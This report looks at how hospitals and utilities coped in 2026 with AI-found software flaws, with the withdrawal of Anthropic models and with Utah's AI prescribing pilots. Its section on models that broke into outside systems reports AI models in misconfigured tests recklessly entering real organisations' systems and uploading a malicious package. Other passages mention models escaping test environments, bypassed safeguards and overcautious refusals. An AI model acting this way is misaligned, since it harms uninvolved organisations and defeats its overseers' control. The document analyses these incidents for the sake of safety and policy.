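When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it limited access to selected organisations so that defenders could start fixing software first. The PHP Foundation had PHP scanned with Mythos earlier in the year, but it credits reports from Calif, OpenAI and Wiz with revealing the full impact of the old flaw. One scan with a capable model is therefore weak assurance that software is safe.

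By November, Calif had found another such flaw, Java4Shell, in the programming language Java. The company said one of its researchers needed an hour to find it and two more to build a working attack, with less than $200 of AI use (Greig, 2026, *CISA warns of 'Java4Shell,' an AI-found Java bug*). Many criminal groups could afford that sum, although it leaves out the researcher's pay and expertise and any searches that found nothing.

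The number of fixes has risen too. Cerrudo (2026) reports in *Oracle's 652 Security Patches Target Java, Critical Flaws* that Oracle released 652 patches in November. Goldstein adds that Apple fixed more than 300 vulnerabilities in a single release in October, and expects the numbers to climb as models keep searching for bugs. The large number of patches is partly good news, since each one removes a flaw that an attacker might have found, but somebody has to install them all.

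Maintainers also have to sort good reports from bad. PHP's security team published 15 vulnerabilities between 1 July and mid-October and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and contractors who read every report before deciding on it. AI helps them group and check reports but has also increased the number they receive.

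### What hospitals and utilities did

Accounts of the October scare mention banks, airlines and government bodies but contain little about hospitals. The response to Java4Shell is better documented. On 17 November CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, urged organisations to patch Java immediately, and Oracle released a fix the same day. Inquisitr's *U.S. hospitals patch Java flaw that could allow remote attacks* (2026) reports that hospital technology teams checked their internal networks, medical devices and internet-facing programs for the flaw. John Riggi, the American Hospital Association's cybersecurity adviser, said the teams were racing to "patch before they hack". The association knew of no harm to hospital operations beyond the work of responding.

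One day after the warning, it was still unclear how many hospitals had finished patching or whether the flaw affected Cerner, Oracle's health records software. CISA warned that copies of Java can sit inside other companies' products without appearing separately in an operator's software inventory, much as AI models can.

There is less public evidence about utilities. The closest example is in Greig's report on the October shutdowns, which cites a notice from Rijkswaterstaat, the agency that runs the main Dutch roads and waterways. A public website is normally separate from the computers that operate locks and pumps, so closing the website need not interrupt the service.

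### Slow patches and rushed ones

A hospital can update an office laptop overnight, but an infusion pump takes longer. The manufacturer has to find out which of its models contain the flawed component, adapt the fix, and test that the pump still delivers the right dose. The hospital, which may own hundreds of pumps, then has to take each one away from patients to update it. Some older devices run software whose supplier has stopped issuing fixes.

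Operators can stop operational technology even less often. Restarting a water plant's control computer may require extra staff on site to run pumps by hand, so plants tend to save updates for planned shutdowns. Until then, they can disconnect equipment from the internet, restrict who can access it, and watch for unusual behaviour. For Java4Shell, CISA similarly suggested that organisations unable to patch at once temporarily limit the data their systems accept.

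Patching quickly has risks of its own. In November, the internal network that staff at the US National Security Agency (NSA) use to exchange classified information failed for about three days. Matishak (2026), in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*, quotes Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as saying that some systems did not "come back up" as expected after staff patched PHP. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* gives the same cause, citing Clayton and several other sources. The NSA describes the work as scheduled routine maintenance. Both descriptions could be true, and neither shows that the work was rushed. But if a patch can disable a network at an agency with deep security expertise, it can do the same at a hospital, where staff would have to fall back on paper records.

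An operator therefore has to compare the risk of an outage with the risk of a break-in. Suppose a patch has a 2 percent chance of causing an outage if a hospital installs it today, and a 0.5 percent chance after a week of testing. If an outage and a break-in would do equal harm, waiting makes sense only if the chance of a break-in during that week is below 1.5 percent. During PHP2Shell the chance may well have been above that for an unprotected booking website, and it was surely much lower for a pump controller with no outside connection. This is why CISA told organisations to patch internet-facing systems first. Hospitals can reduce both risks by updating a few machines first and keeping a way to restore the old version.

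### Models that broke into outside systems

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where programmers could have downloaded it.

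Anthropic's September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, concludes that the configuration was only partly to blame, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. UK government testers reported a separate incident.

CNN reported in August that a Meta model had broken into another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems. OpenAI agents also compromised Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for download. A break-in at such a host could affect critical services. For example, a hospital that runs an open model on its own machines could download tampered files that introduce a fault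 into its systems.

Nobody meant to attack these organisations in the tests, but at first this makes little difference to their security teams. A hospital that sees an unknown intruder in its network may have to disconnect its records system, whether the intruder is a criminal or an AI model from a badly isolated test. The developer can work out what happened from its own logs, while the hospital might see only a strange login and a few changed files.

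The developer's warning to the organisation therefore matters more than its public announcement. A warning within an hour could spare a hospital days of searching for an attacker who did not exist, but a month later the hospital would already have done that search or would never have noticed the intrusion. The publication dates do not show when the warnings went out.

The developers probably disclosed these cases mostly by choice. California requires them to report critical safety incidents, but that term mainly covers death, injury, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developer. An intrusion during a test that involved none of these would usually fall outside it. An organisation whose systems a model had entered might have had its own duty to report, for example if the intrusion exposed patients' data.

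Better testing could prevent some of these intrusions. Telling a model that it is in a simulation is a weak safeguard if the network can reach the outside world. Before each test, someone who did not build the setup should try to reach the internet from inside it, and the test should start only if the attempt fails.

### Who gets a warning in time

Coordinated disclosure worked quickly for the organizations it included. The BSI took part in planning before the PHP fix came out, and distributors received the fix early. Redmond (2026), in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*, reports that the makers of Laravel, a popular toolkit for building PHP websites, worked directly with the foundation to update their hosting services. A hospital that was not included had about a day's public notice, without details of the flaws.

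It would be hard to include every hospital in early warnings about software flaws. If each organisation that knows a secret has a 1 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 40 percent with 50 organisations and more than 99 percent with 500. Maintainers therefore have good reason to tell only those who can protect many others at once, such as hosting companies and makers of widely used products. This leaves out operators that run their own servers and does not help those on versions too old to receive a fix.

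Information-sharing centres reach more operators. These are membership organisations, usually one per sector, that pass security warnings between operators and government. Health-ISAC serves health care, E-ISAC electricity and WaterISAC water. The centres are best at spreading facts that every member can use immediately, such as the name of a flaw, the affected versions and the signs of an attack. ASPR's *Cyber Safety Is Patient Safety* (2026) describes the HHS Cyber Gateway, a federal website where US hospitals can also get alerts and guidance. ASPR is the agency that coordinates the health department's work on protecting the sector.

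Alerts are less useful to an operator with nobody to act on them. *US launches program to deliver free cybersecurity help to rural hospitals* (Geller, 2026) describes small and rural health care organisations as among the country's most vulnerable critical infrastructure. A small hospital may receive the warning about Java on the same afternoon as a large one, but have no one who can find out which of its devices contain Java. The free federal help that Geller reports addresses this gap better than another mailing list would. *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, is preparing playbooks for defending against frontier models, but a small hospital will also need staff to carry them out.

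Neither coordinated disclosure nor an information-sharing centre is well suited to a case in which an AI model breaks into a hospital's systems during a test. Coordinated disclosure handles software flaws, but the first thing to report here is what the model did. An information-sharing centre can warn its members only if someone reports the incident to it, and the hospital may not know that an AI model was involved. The developer would have to call the hospital directly, which requires a security contact who can be reached at night, and then give the sector's centre enough detail for other members to check their own logs.

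## When a model is withdrawn by order or by choice

An operator can lose access to a working model because a government bans it, the developer retires it, or a regulator orders the developer to shut it down. Engineers can usually repair an outage within hours, but a withdrawal may be permanent, and the people who decide on it may know little about the services that use the model. In 2026 the US government cut off users' access to Anthropic's models twice, first by barring federal agencies from using them and then through export controls.

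### The exclusion of Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In late 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February 2026 to agree. He said that if it refused, he would either exclude the company or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

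About an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency in a social media post to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies "like the Department of War". Hegseth then barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk, and a memo two days later gave defence offices 180 days to remove its products from all their systems.

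The phase-out, as worded, could have covered any agency already using Claude, but many civilian agencies cut off access within days. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform the same day. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use Claude on 28 February. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs the country's largest hospital system, suspended access on 3 March. The court did not say what the department's staff had used Claude for or whether patients noticed.

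The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Three days after the President's order, staff were therefore still working out which tasks relied on the model. The court later held that the health and veterans' departments had taken only interim measures, but the distinction made little difference to anyone who had lost a tool.

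### What switching involved

Contractors had to work out whether the orders covered them. In *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*, the law firm Polsinelli advised them to check immediately where they used Anthropic's technology and to prepare contingency plans. Trade associations told the California court that contracts had been terminated and "workflows thrown into disarray", and that members did not know which rules applied to products containing work done with Claude. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. Some users could switch quickly, as one Anthropic partner did when it moved a Food and Drug Administration contract to a competing model.

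The Pentagon had a harder task because Claude had been the only AI model it allowed in classified settings. Fortune (2026) quotes an official who described a "whoa moment" when leaders realised how dependent they were on one supplier "without another alternative".

According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, swapping one model for another on a classified network would take minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it would take much longer. A contractor executive quoted by Parameter expected security recertification of the replacement systems to take even longer, at 12 to 18 months, and some staff went back to Microsoft Excel for data queries that Claude had handled. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that some users delayed the change, hoping the dispute would end. One contractor complained that xAI's Grok often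 gave inconsistent answers to the same query.

By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). *Pentagon Tests OpenAI and Google Models to Replace Anthropic’s Claude*, from the minor website Tax Heal, adds that 25 "super users" gave the candidates identical prompts. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that in September officials expected to finish moving classified work off Anthropic by October. October is about seven months after the order, so the estimates of 12 to 18 months look too long, at least for the move itself. It is less clear whether the replacements do the work as well as Claude did. A hospital or water utility would have far less money and technical help for such a change.

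### What the courts decided

The government relied on two laws, and the courts have so far reached opposite conclusions about them. On 26 March, the California court suspended the President's order, Hegseth's order and the designation under a 2010 defence procurement law. On 27 August, it ruled that all three were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and that the government had denied the company a fair process. Agencies may still choose another supplier for ordinary reasons.

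The other designation rests on a 2018 law about supply chain security. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely. For now, the Pentagon's exclusion remains in force, but the ban covering civilian agencies does not.

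The court win left the model's status unclear to those who wanted to use it. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* that in June, civilian agencies were eager for Anthropic's new Mythos model but had no guidance from the White House.

The judges also differed over how much control a developer keeps. The D.C. Circuit stressed that restrictions trained into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. The government's lawyers repeatedly cited a 2025 incident in which the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. Such a refusal is a small withdrawal for a public health agency, because the model is available but won't do part of the job.

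The California court put more weight on unrebutted evidence that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on defence systems. Anthropic could not have withdrawn the Pentagon's copy of Claude overnight, and users there lost access because their own leaders banned it. Most hospitals use models over the internet that run on the developer's or a cloud company's computers, so they can lose access within minutes.

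### The June export order and Britain's response

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. The order gave no details, but the company believed the government was worried about a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Access began to return on 1 July, 19 days later (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

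Anthropic's other models kept running, so a customer could fall back on an older Claude model if its vendor supported one and someone had tested it. This is the easiest kind of fallback to arrange, but it would not have helped federal agencies in February, when the order covered the whole company.

The suspension alarmed British officials. In July a parliamentary committee warned that foreign powers could remove access to key technologies, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026). The Financial Times then reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent review of the effects of losing frontier models. According to Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone’s Problem* (2026), a vendor's summary of that report, the review covers how much British companies lose if they wait even a few weeks for a new model that competitors already have,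 and whether foreign users of the newest models could exploit flaws in British systems before anyone patches them.

Critical services have more reason to worry about security than about a short delay in getting a model. A hospital that tests new tools properly would need more than a few weeks to adopt one anyway, so a short wait would do it little harm. But if attackers have a model that British defenders lack, the attackers may find flaws in the hospital's software first.

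In September the government followed with a £1.1 billion plan for national control over critical digital resources, described in SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan*. The White House had also blocked British officials from testing advanced US models. It reversed the block in October, according to a Telegraph report cited by Butcher (2026) in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. The block mattered for assurance because the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch and is one of the few outside bodies that does such work.

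### Ordinary retirement

Developers also withdraw models routinely, because old models occupy chips that newer ones could use. In 2025 Anthropic promised customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud, promised at least 60 days for fully released models and 30 for previews. These terms can change, so an operator should check the current ones for each model it uses.

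Chatbot users may get no notice. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed older models from ChatGPT the same day, then brought GPT-4o back for paying users after complaints. Companies that had built products on GPT-4o through the API kept access. Hospital staff who use a public chatbot without approval could lose a familiar model this way.

A hospital that uses a model through a vendor's product may not get the full 60 days to prepare. If the vendor spends 40 days adapting the product, the hospital has 20 left to test the new version and train staff. But retirements are frequent and happen on announced dates, so operators can use them to practise for a sudden withdrawal.

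### Emergency shutdown

State shutdown orders in California may become another way to lose access to a model. On 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations, not yet law, that would let it order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and require developers to have verified procedures for shutting down their models. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced them alongside proposals on safety standards and independent testing.

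The announcement cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and attacked outside systems. If a model is breaking into hospitals, each hour may bring more victims, but a lawsuit would take months. The developer might hesitate to shut the model down, because it would lose revenue and the evidence may still be uncertain. Verified shutdown procedures would be useful even if the state never gave an order, since a company that has never rehearsed a shutdown may be unable to carry one out quickly.

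The same order would also stop the model in places where it was doing no harm. Nurses might start a shift without chart summaries. An agent halfway through moving 200 appointments might leave some patients booked twice and others not at all. At a power company, an assistant that sorts alarms could disappear during a storm, when operators have the most alarms. Few utilities let AI control equipment directly, so today a shutdown would mostly cause delay and missed information. But it would happen everywhere at once, so hospitals in Ohio or England would lose the model along with those in California.

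Lawmakers could exempt hospitals and utilities from an order to withdraw a model. That would work well if the order was meant to stop criminals misusing the public version, but badly if the model itself had a dangerous fault, because the exempt organizations would still be exposed to it. Attackers would also have a reason to steal a hospital's account, since it would still give access to the model.

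A staged shutdown is more flexible. The developer might cut off agents' access to other software within minutes, close public accounts within an hour, and keep text-only answers available to critical services for another day. The models that broke into outside organisations during tests in 2026 did so by running commands, so cutting off their tools would have stopped them. This approach fails if the text itself is dangerous, for example if a model has started giving harmful medical advice.

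Officials would also need to know which services they were about to interrupt. They could consult a register of dependent services, but developers often know only their direct customers, so vendors would have to name the services they supply. The register would also be useful to attackers, so the state would have to restrict access to it. Even a rough version, with a night-time telephone number for each sector, would let officials give hospitals an hour's warning.

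Tested fallbacks are the best of these options because they also help with outages, retirements and bans. They take the longest to prepare, so operators would need them in place before the state first used its power.

### What continuity assurance consists of

Continuity assurance is evidence that a service can carry on without its model. It starts with a maximum tolerable time, which is how long the service can run without the model before the harm becomes unacceptable. This might be two days for a tool that writes clinic notes and a few minutes for one that sorts alarms in a storm. The people who do the work should set it, because they know what goes wrong when it falls behind. (Financial regulators in the EU and UK already expect banks to plan around limits on disruption.)

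When a model is withdrawn, the operator needs a fallback that staff have practised. A doctor who joined after the AI tool arrived may never have written a discharge summary from scratch. A hospital can switch the tool off for one shift every few months and measure how long the work takes.

It also helps to have a second model ready. Staff should test it on the same cases as the first, since instructions written for one model may work poorly with another. They should repeat the test when either model changes.

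The contract should require the developer to give notice of retirements and major updates, let the operator stay on an old version for a fixed period, and help move data and instructions elsewhere. These terms help when the developer itself decides to retire or change a model, but not when a government orders it withdrawn, because no contract can oblige a company to break the law. Lumenova AI, which sells AI governance software, adds that one named person should be responsible for regularly reviewing the whole plan.

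This example and its figures are invented. A hospital discharges 60 patients a day. An AI tool drafts each discharge summary, and a doctor checks it in 10 minutes. Writing one by hand takes 30 minutes. The hospital decides that no more than 40 discharged patients should be waiting for a summary, because their family physicians need to know about new drugs. If the tool is withdrawn, two doctors can each leave their outpatient clinics for six hours a day to write summaries, which means cancelling 36 20-minute appointments a day.

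| Fallback | Doctor-hours per day | Summaries finished per day | Time until 40 patients are waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, no extra doctors | 10 | 20 | 1 day |
| By hand, two extra doctors | 22 | 44 | 2.5 days |
| By hand, two extra doctors, all staff out of practice (40 minutes each) | 22 | 33 | 1.5 days |
| Second model, two extra doctors (15 minutes' checking each) | 22 | All 60, plus up to 28 from the backlog | Never |

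Suppose the hospital has already tested a second model and signed a contract for it, and needs two days to connect it. If its doctors have kept in practice, 32 patients are waiting by then, which is within the limit. If they are out of practice, the plan fails because 54 are waiting, which is over the limit.

A hospital that had not chosen a second model might need six weeks to test and buy one. With 60 days' notice of a retirement, it could finish before the old model stopped. After an order like the one in June, it would have to test and buy a replacement while doing the old model's work by hand. That would take 20 extra doctor-hours every day, and the hospital would cancel about 2,500 appointments in total.

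### Why a second model may fail too

Models from different developers often run in the same cloud company's data centres, and an operator may reach two of them through one vendor's software, one login system and one network link. If two models are each unavailable one day in 100 and their outages are independent, both will be down together about once in 27 years, but that rises to about once in two and a half years if a tenth of each model's outages come from a cloud they share.

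The models may also share weaknesses. Developers train them on much of the same text, so they can make the same mistakes, and a trick that gets past one model's safeguards sometimes works on another. In June Anthropic said that other publicly available models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5 without a bypass. If that was right, the government had a similar reason to restrict those models, and a customer that had switched to one of them could have lost it too. A British hospital that uses any two American models risks losing both to an export order.

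A popular second model may also be overloaded when operators need it. If thousands of operators lose the same model on the same evening, many will switch to the same substitute, and its developer may not have enough computing power for everyone. An operator can pay to reserve capacity in advance.

An open model on the hospital's own computers avoids most of these problems. No developer can switch it off, and it keeps working during an internet outage. But it may do the job less well, the hospital has to maintain it, and a legal ban on using it would still apply. Older software and paper forms have even less in common with the first model. Operators can check any fallback for hidden links to the main tool by running it for a day with that tool's cloud connection, login and vendor software switched off.

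## Utah's AI prescribing pilots and assurance in hospitals

Utah is letting companies test AI systems that prescribe drugs, with doctors checking fewer decisions as each pilot goes on. Doctronic's system renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. Nolla Health's system has prescribed new acne treatments since 5 October 2026. The state has published its conditions for both pilots, so readers can work out how much evidence of safety the pilots can produce. Most language models in hospitals face no such conditions, because US law exempts much of that software from review and leaves the testing to the hospital.

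### Renewals and new prescriptions

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can agree not to enforce a particular rule against one company for up to 12 months, in return for safeguards and data. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the regulator for the field must also sign the agreement. For prescribing, that is usually the Division of Professional Licensing.

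A Doctronic patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, other drugs and recent changes in health. The system checks a prescription network for a newer version of the prescription. If the case fits clinical guidelines, the system sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it refers the patient to a doctor. It may not change a dose or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the permitted drugs range from vitamin D to blood thinners. The law firm Dinsmore puts the price at $4 a renewal in *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

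Nolla serves adults with mild to moderate acne, who pay $4.99 a month and upload photos of their faces. Its system maps the skin and chooses from a short list of creams and gels. It must block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. Patients check in weekly and can reach a clinician at any hour, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

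In both pilots, doctors check every prescription at first. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) gives the company's description of Nolla's stages, which differs from the state's.

| Doctors' checks | Doctronic | Nolla, as the company presents it | Nolla, as the state describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before the prescription goes out | First 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs | First 100 patients | Every prescription, by two doctors |
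| Review afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient | Weekly, after at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops" across hundreds of cases |
| Sampling | 5–10% a month | A weekly sample | At least 10% a month |

A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that must block a prescription. The state's version is stricter at the start because it requires two doctors and a measured result, while the company's requires one doctor and a count of patients. Accounts also differ slightly on the second stage. KSL and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describe it as covering about 500 more patients, which would make 600 in all.

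The Doctronic agreement does not name the underlying model. It describes "a multi-agent AI system" and requires the company to tell patients that they are dealing with generative AI, so the service uses a language model, but it could be a frontier model or a much smaller one. The state's answers and the press accounts of Nolla don't name a model either, so a patient or pharmacist can't tell whether a fault in, say, one of OpenAI's models would affect either service.

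The office can end a pilot at any time for any reason. Doctronic can also withdraw from its own pilot. The Medical Licensing Board, whose members are mostly doctors, only advises.

Both companies report to the state every month. Doctronic's reports must include the numbers of accepted and refused requests, how often doctors agreed with the system, and any complaints. The company must also report any harm to a patient's health that it learns of, but the agreement sets no deadline. Nolla must report a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach within 24 hours, and doctors must then go back to approving every prescription in advance.

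### What 100 or 500 clean cases can show

If Nolla's doctors find no errors in the first 100 cases, the true error rate might still be above zero, since a system that errs once in 200 cases will often get through 100 without a mistake. Statisticians therefore ask how high the rate could be before 100 cases without an error would be surprising.

If the system errs at a rate *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance is 5 percent when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. That value of *p* is the 95 percent upper limit on the error rate, which is 3 percent after 100 cases without an error. If the true rate were higher, the doctors would have had at least a 95 percent chance of seeing an error.

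| Cases with no error found | Upper limit if reviewers notice every error | Upper limit if they notice half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000 |

A single error makes the result worse. With one error in 100 cases, the limit rises from 3 percent to about 4.7 percent.

Whether 0.6 percent is good enough depends on the drug. The wrong acne cream would probably cause sore skin or waste a few weeks, and many patients might accept that risk for $4.99. For a blood thinner, six serious errors in 1,000 renewals would be alarming. To support an error rate of 1 in 10,000 within a one-year pilot, a company would need about 82 error-free cases every day, each checked by a doctor.

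The calculation assumes that later patients resemble the early ones. People who sign up for an AI prescription in its first week may be younger, healthier and more careful with forms than those who arrive a year later. Doctronic's original plan had a related weakness. Its first stage ended after 250 prescriptions in total, spread over nearly 200 drugs, so doctors might have seen a given drug once or never. The state improved the plan by requiring 250 in each group of drugs. It also removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and the headache drug butalbital from the list.

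The same problem affects the hard stops. If only 10 of 300 patients have a reason to be refused, a record of no missed hard stops is based on just 10 cases, and the true rate of missed stops could be as high as 26 percent. (The 3/*n* shortcut gives 30 percent, but it is rough for so few cases.) Testers can avoid this problem by running a few thousand invented cases of pregnant or severely affected patients through the system before launch.

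The model must also stay the same. If a developer updates it after the 400th patient, the first 400 cases have tested only the old version. The company could rerun those cases on the new version and have doctors review every answer that changed. This is much less work than starting again, but it won't reveal problems with new kinds of patients.

Finally, the reviewers have to notice errors. A doctor who has approved 90 sensible prescriptions in a row may barely read the 91st. If reviewers notice only half of the errors, the limit doubles. Two doctors who each independently notice half would together catch three quarters, and the limit after 100 clean cases would be 4 percent. This is a good argument for the two-doctor rule, provided the second doctor can't see the first's decision.

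Reviewers who have only the information the AI had cannot detect some errors. If a patient forgets to mention a kidney problem, for example, the AI and the doctor may both approve a harmful drug, and the file will show that they agreed. Reviewers can catch such a mistake only by following up with the patient.

Sampling is weaker still. If a service issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, makes one serious error in every 1,000, and has doctors check a tenth of the prescriptions, the first such error will take ten months on average to appear in the sample. Sampling can catch a sudden large drop in quality, but the state will depend on complaints and reports of harm to find rare errors.

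The companies' figures mostly measure agreement with clinicians. Nolla told ASCO AI in Oncology that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its system's recommendations, and its medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested over 10,000 cases beforehand. At 96 percent agreement, 10,000 cases would contain 400 disagreements, and the important question is how many of those were dangerous. In Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), a state spokesperson cites a match of over 99 percent for Doctronic. A similar figure in the company's proposal comes from 500 urgent-care consultations, which are a different task from renewing a blood pressure prescription.

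### The Medical Board's objections

In a letter dated 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. They also argued that every renewal is a clinical decision, because a doctor may need to adjust the dose, look for side effects or notice that the drug no longer works. Without this review, they wrote, a patient might stay on the wrong treatment for years.

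The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the AI office replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic* (2026) that doctors were still approving every renewal, that medical specialists had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the system asks about the things the Board listed. They added that the Board should have written its letter in a public meeting. The Utah Medical Board (2026) ratified the letter unanimously at its May meeting.

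The state's main reply holds only for the first stage, because the Board was worried about renewals that no doctor sees in advance, and those begin in the second stage. The reply about the system's questions is better. Doctronic points out in its proposal that doctors often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, so a careful questionnaire might improve on ordinary practice, even if it falls short of the reassessment the Board describes.

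Alan Smith, the Board's chair, raised the problem of patients who leave things out of their medical history, on purpose or by accident. Requiring a check of the patient's existing health record would help. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighed such a requirement against how little information doctors often have when they renew prescriptions themselves. The state later listed better use of records among its improvements to the pilot in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Board.

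Critics quoted by Axios feared that people with addictions would trick the system into supplying drugs. Excluding controlled substances removes most of that risk, though outside testers did find ways to manipulate Doctronic's system. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page mentions those tests in an update written about three months after launch, when the pilot was still in its first stage. By then, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. The office's slides add that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another, which is encouraging but doesn't show that the decisions were correct.

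Responsibility is less clear than the state suggests. Utah stresses that a licensed doctor's name is on every prescription and that patients can still sue. Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also forbids the company to disclaim liability for medical harm in its terms of service. But the doctor named on a renewal that the AI handled may never have looked at the case, and under the Doctronic agreement the state will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber.

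Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, raised a different objection with ASCO AI in Oncology. A state can suspend its own rules but not federal ones, and Nolla's system may be a medical device that needs federal review. The state says its pilots leave federal authority untouched, which is correct but doesn't settle whether Nolla's system needs that review.

### When the software is a medical device

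The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software counts as one if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, software must meet all four of these conditions.

| Condition | A tool that meets it | A tool that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| It does not analyse medical images or signals | Reads a doctor's typed notes | Reads a CT scan or a heart tracing |
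| It works from ordinary medical information | Uses drug lists and published guidelines | Uses a continuous stream of glucose readings |
| It advises a health professional | Suggests antibiotics to a doctor | Tells a patient which cream to use |
| The professional can check the basis for the advice | Shows the guideline and the test results it used | Gives a bare answer in an emergency, with no time to check |

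The FDA loosened its reading of these conditions in January 2026, when it revised its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*. Under the 2022 version, software counted as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against such software when only one option makes clinical sense and the software meets the other conditions.

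The last condition is hard to apply to language models. A model can produce a fluent explanation with references, and the doctor can check whether the references support the advice. But the explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer, and a busy doctor may be reassured by the references without opening them.

Nolla's system appears to fall outside the exemption both because it advises patients and because it analyses photographs. Doctronic's system also deals directly with patients. This doesn't prove that either company is breaking the law. The FDA chooses not to enforce its rules against some low-risk software, and Doctronic might argue that its system practises medicine, which the FDA does not regulate. The FDA still needs to answer Gerke's question.

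Most hospital uses of language models are not regulated as medical devices. Software that only writes notes or handles administration is generally not a device, so the FDA does not review the typical tool that listens to consultations. About three quarters of hospitals have such a tool. Intended use also matters, so a general chatbot that its developer does not market for diagnosis usually falls outside device rules, even if doctors regularly consult it about diagnoses.

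### Changing a device after review

The maker of a reviewed device normally needs another FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This requirement suits a pacemaker better than software that changes every few weeks. In 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" for future changes. In its guidance, the FDA asks the company to describe each planned change, explain how it will test it, and assess what might go wrong. If a change stays within the approved plan, the company can make it without another review.

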